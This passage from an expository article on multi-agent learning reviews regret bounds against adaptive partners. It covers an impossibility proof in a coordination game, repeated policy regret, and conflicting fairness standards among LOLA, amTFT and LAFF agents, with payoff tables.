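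Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider a more forgiving Bob, whom they call open-ended. Whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to some action from now on, her long-run average payoff is the same as if she had played it from the start. No early mistake does permanent damage, but trying each action for a while and keeping the best can still fail, because Bob may take longer and longer to respond.

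Ordinary learners can behave this way too. In fictitious play, an agent responds to the overall frequencies of its partner's past moves. If Alice has played one action 1,000 times and then switches to another, Bob may need to see about 1,000 rounds of the new action before he follows. If Alice tried the new action for only 500 rounds, she would conclude that it was worthless.

### The impossibility proof

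Loftin and Oliehoek prove their theorem with a coordination game. Alice and Bob each choose one of $N$ actions, and Alice gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Bob knows Alice's algorithm but not the outcomes of her random choices. The proof considers two kinds of learner.

A learner of the first kind eventually settles on one action. Bob works out in advance which action Alice is least likely to settle on. He plays at random until she has very probably settled, then matches only that action and otherwise keeps playing at random. If Alice had always played that action, she would have averaged 1. In most cases she has settled on a different one and gets $1/N$. With ten actions, her expected average is at most about 0.2.

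The second kind of learner never stops exploring. Each time Alice switches to a new action, Bob works out how long she is likely to keep it. He plays at random until that time has passed, then starts to match her. Alice nearly always switches again before he does, so she still averages about $1/N$, although any action would have earned her 1 if she had stayed with it.

A learner might also decide at random whether to settle. Bob can still choose the better of his two strategies, and for $N \ge 3$ this leaves Alice with an adaptive regret of at least

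$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as Bob likes. With three actions the bound is about 0.06 per round, with ten it is 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

Loftin and Oliehoek point out a loophole in the proof. When Alice may or may not settle, Bob's prediction can require a calculation that never ends, so no program could play his strategy. It is not known whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable open-ended partner. But the algorithms they discuss that guarantee low adaptive regret against more predictable partners all keep exploring forever, so the second half of the proof applies to them.

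The theorem also does not account for Bob's motives. If he shared Alice's payoff, his strategy would hurt them both for most of the game. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that a partner adapts for a reason. For example, Bob might use a complicated strategy only if he expected it to do better than a simpler one. If he is certain that Alice will always play the first action, he has no reason to adopt a strategy that would keep punishing her for playing the second.

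The theorem does not apply to LAFF because LAFF guarantees low regret only against followers that adapt quickly enough. They must adapt within a time roughly proportional to how long LAFF took to settle down, plus an allowance for learning that grows more slowly than the length of the match. Bob's delays have no such limit, so LAFF would treat him as an adversary and aim only for its security value, which is $1/N$ in the coordination game.

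### Regret against opponents who respond

Mingyang Liu and colleagues take a similar approach in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026). They define Repeated Policy Regret, which compares what the agent earned with what the best alternative strategies would have earned, given how the opponents would have responded. Both the alternatives and the opponents may change over time. By this measure, the average regret of two tit-for-tat players tends to zero.

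Liu and colleagues prove that low regret requires that the alternative strategies not change too quickly and that neither they nor the opponents have perfect memory. Limiting memory to a fixed number of rounds isn't enough, because a player can use its recent moves to record older events. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of past events fades exponentially, so if two histories agree on the most recent rounds, earlier differences can have very little effect on what the player does next.

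They then give algorithms that keep regret low. One minimises a simpler, local version of regret, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time. Its theorem assumes fading so strong that opponents respond very weakly. In a two-player game, no change in history may alter the probability of any action by a factor of more than 8/7, so an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can vary its chance of cooperating by at most about 7 percentage points. In the running example, this variation raises the agent's payoff by at most 0.05 per round, while cooperating lowers it by 0.25. Defection therefore remains the best policy against every opponent the theorem covers.

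Another algorithm allows much stronger reciprocity. Each player may react sharply to the last few rounds, as long as it plays every action with at least some small probability, as tit-for-tat with occasional random moves does. However, the opponents must change their strategies slowly, and after each round the agent has to learn what probabilities they assigned to their actions in every possible situation, which a real opponent would seldom reveal.

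Low regret of this kind also implies a minimum long-run average payoff. The alternatives used to measure regret include playing nearly safe in every round, so an agent with low regret can't average much less than that would have earned. But this holds only against opponents that satisfy the conditions, and an adversary might not satisfy them.

### Competing ideas of fairness

LAFF's threats all enforce one particular standard of fairness. This causes little trouble in the Prisoner's Dilemma and other symmetric games, because under any impartial standard the players should be treated alike if they can use a shared coin flip. Stastny and colleagues study asymmetric games, where reasonable standards conflict.

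One is the B-or-S game from the discussion of amTFT, where mismatched choices give both players nothing. Choosing B together (4 and 1) maximises the total payoff, and choosing S together (2 each) maximises the lower payoff. Flipping a coin between the two gives 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of the payoffs, another well-known standard. Some demands are still unreasonable, since 1 and 11 would not be better than 15 and 10 by any impartial standard.

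An earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (2021), gives the results in detail. They trained 40 pairs of agents with each method and compared partners that had trained together with partners from separate training runs. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
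| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximise the total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both dislike inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness, so different training runs settled on different solutions by chance. When agents from separate runs met, they got almost exactly their security values of 1.33 and 0.67, as if they had never learned to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from separate runs did cooperate. Tests that use only symmetric dilemmas, or only partners that trained together, would not reveal the problem.

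As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues tried letting agents announce, before playing, which standards they would accept. If the agents share any standards, they pick one of those at random. If not, each plays by its own preference. The table shows both players' payoffs.

| | Player 2 accepts only S | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

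This is Chicken again, with stubbornness in place of going straight. Each player gains by insisting on its favourite standard if the other is flexible, but if both insist, both get nothing. When the players have no conflicting preferences and only need to agree on something, accepting everything is the best policy.

LAFF would apply yet another standard to this game, equalising the players' gains over their security values. They would choose B together in 22% of rounds and S together in the rest, for average payoffs of about 2.44 and 1.78. This split also depends on the units. If the second player's payoffs were counted in half-points, which doubles the numbers, the players would choose B together in 50% of rounds under the same rule.

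Suppose LAFF is player 1 and its partner always chooses S, believing that equal payoffs are fair. Both would get 2 per round if LAFF agreed. But 2 is below LAFF's threshold of 2.44, so in a long enough match it would classify the partner as exploitative. Under the algorithm's rules, it would then play its own solution, choosing B in 22% of rounds while the partner chose S, and each would average about 1.56. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may stop LAFF from cooperating with partners who follow a different but intuitively fair standard. A lower threshold would let LAFF accept this partner but also let an exploiter ask for more.
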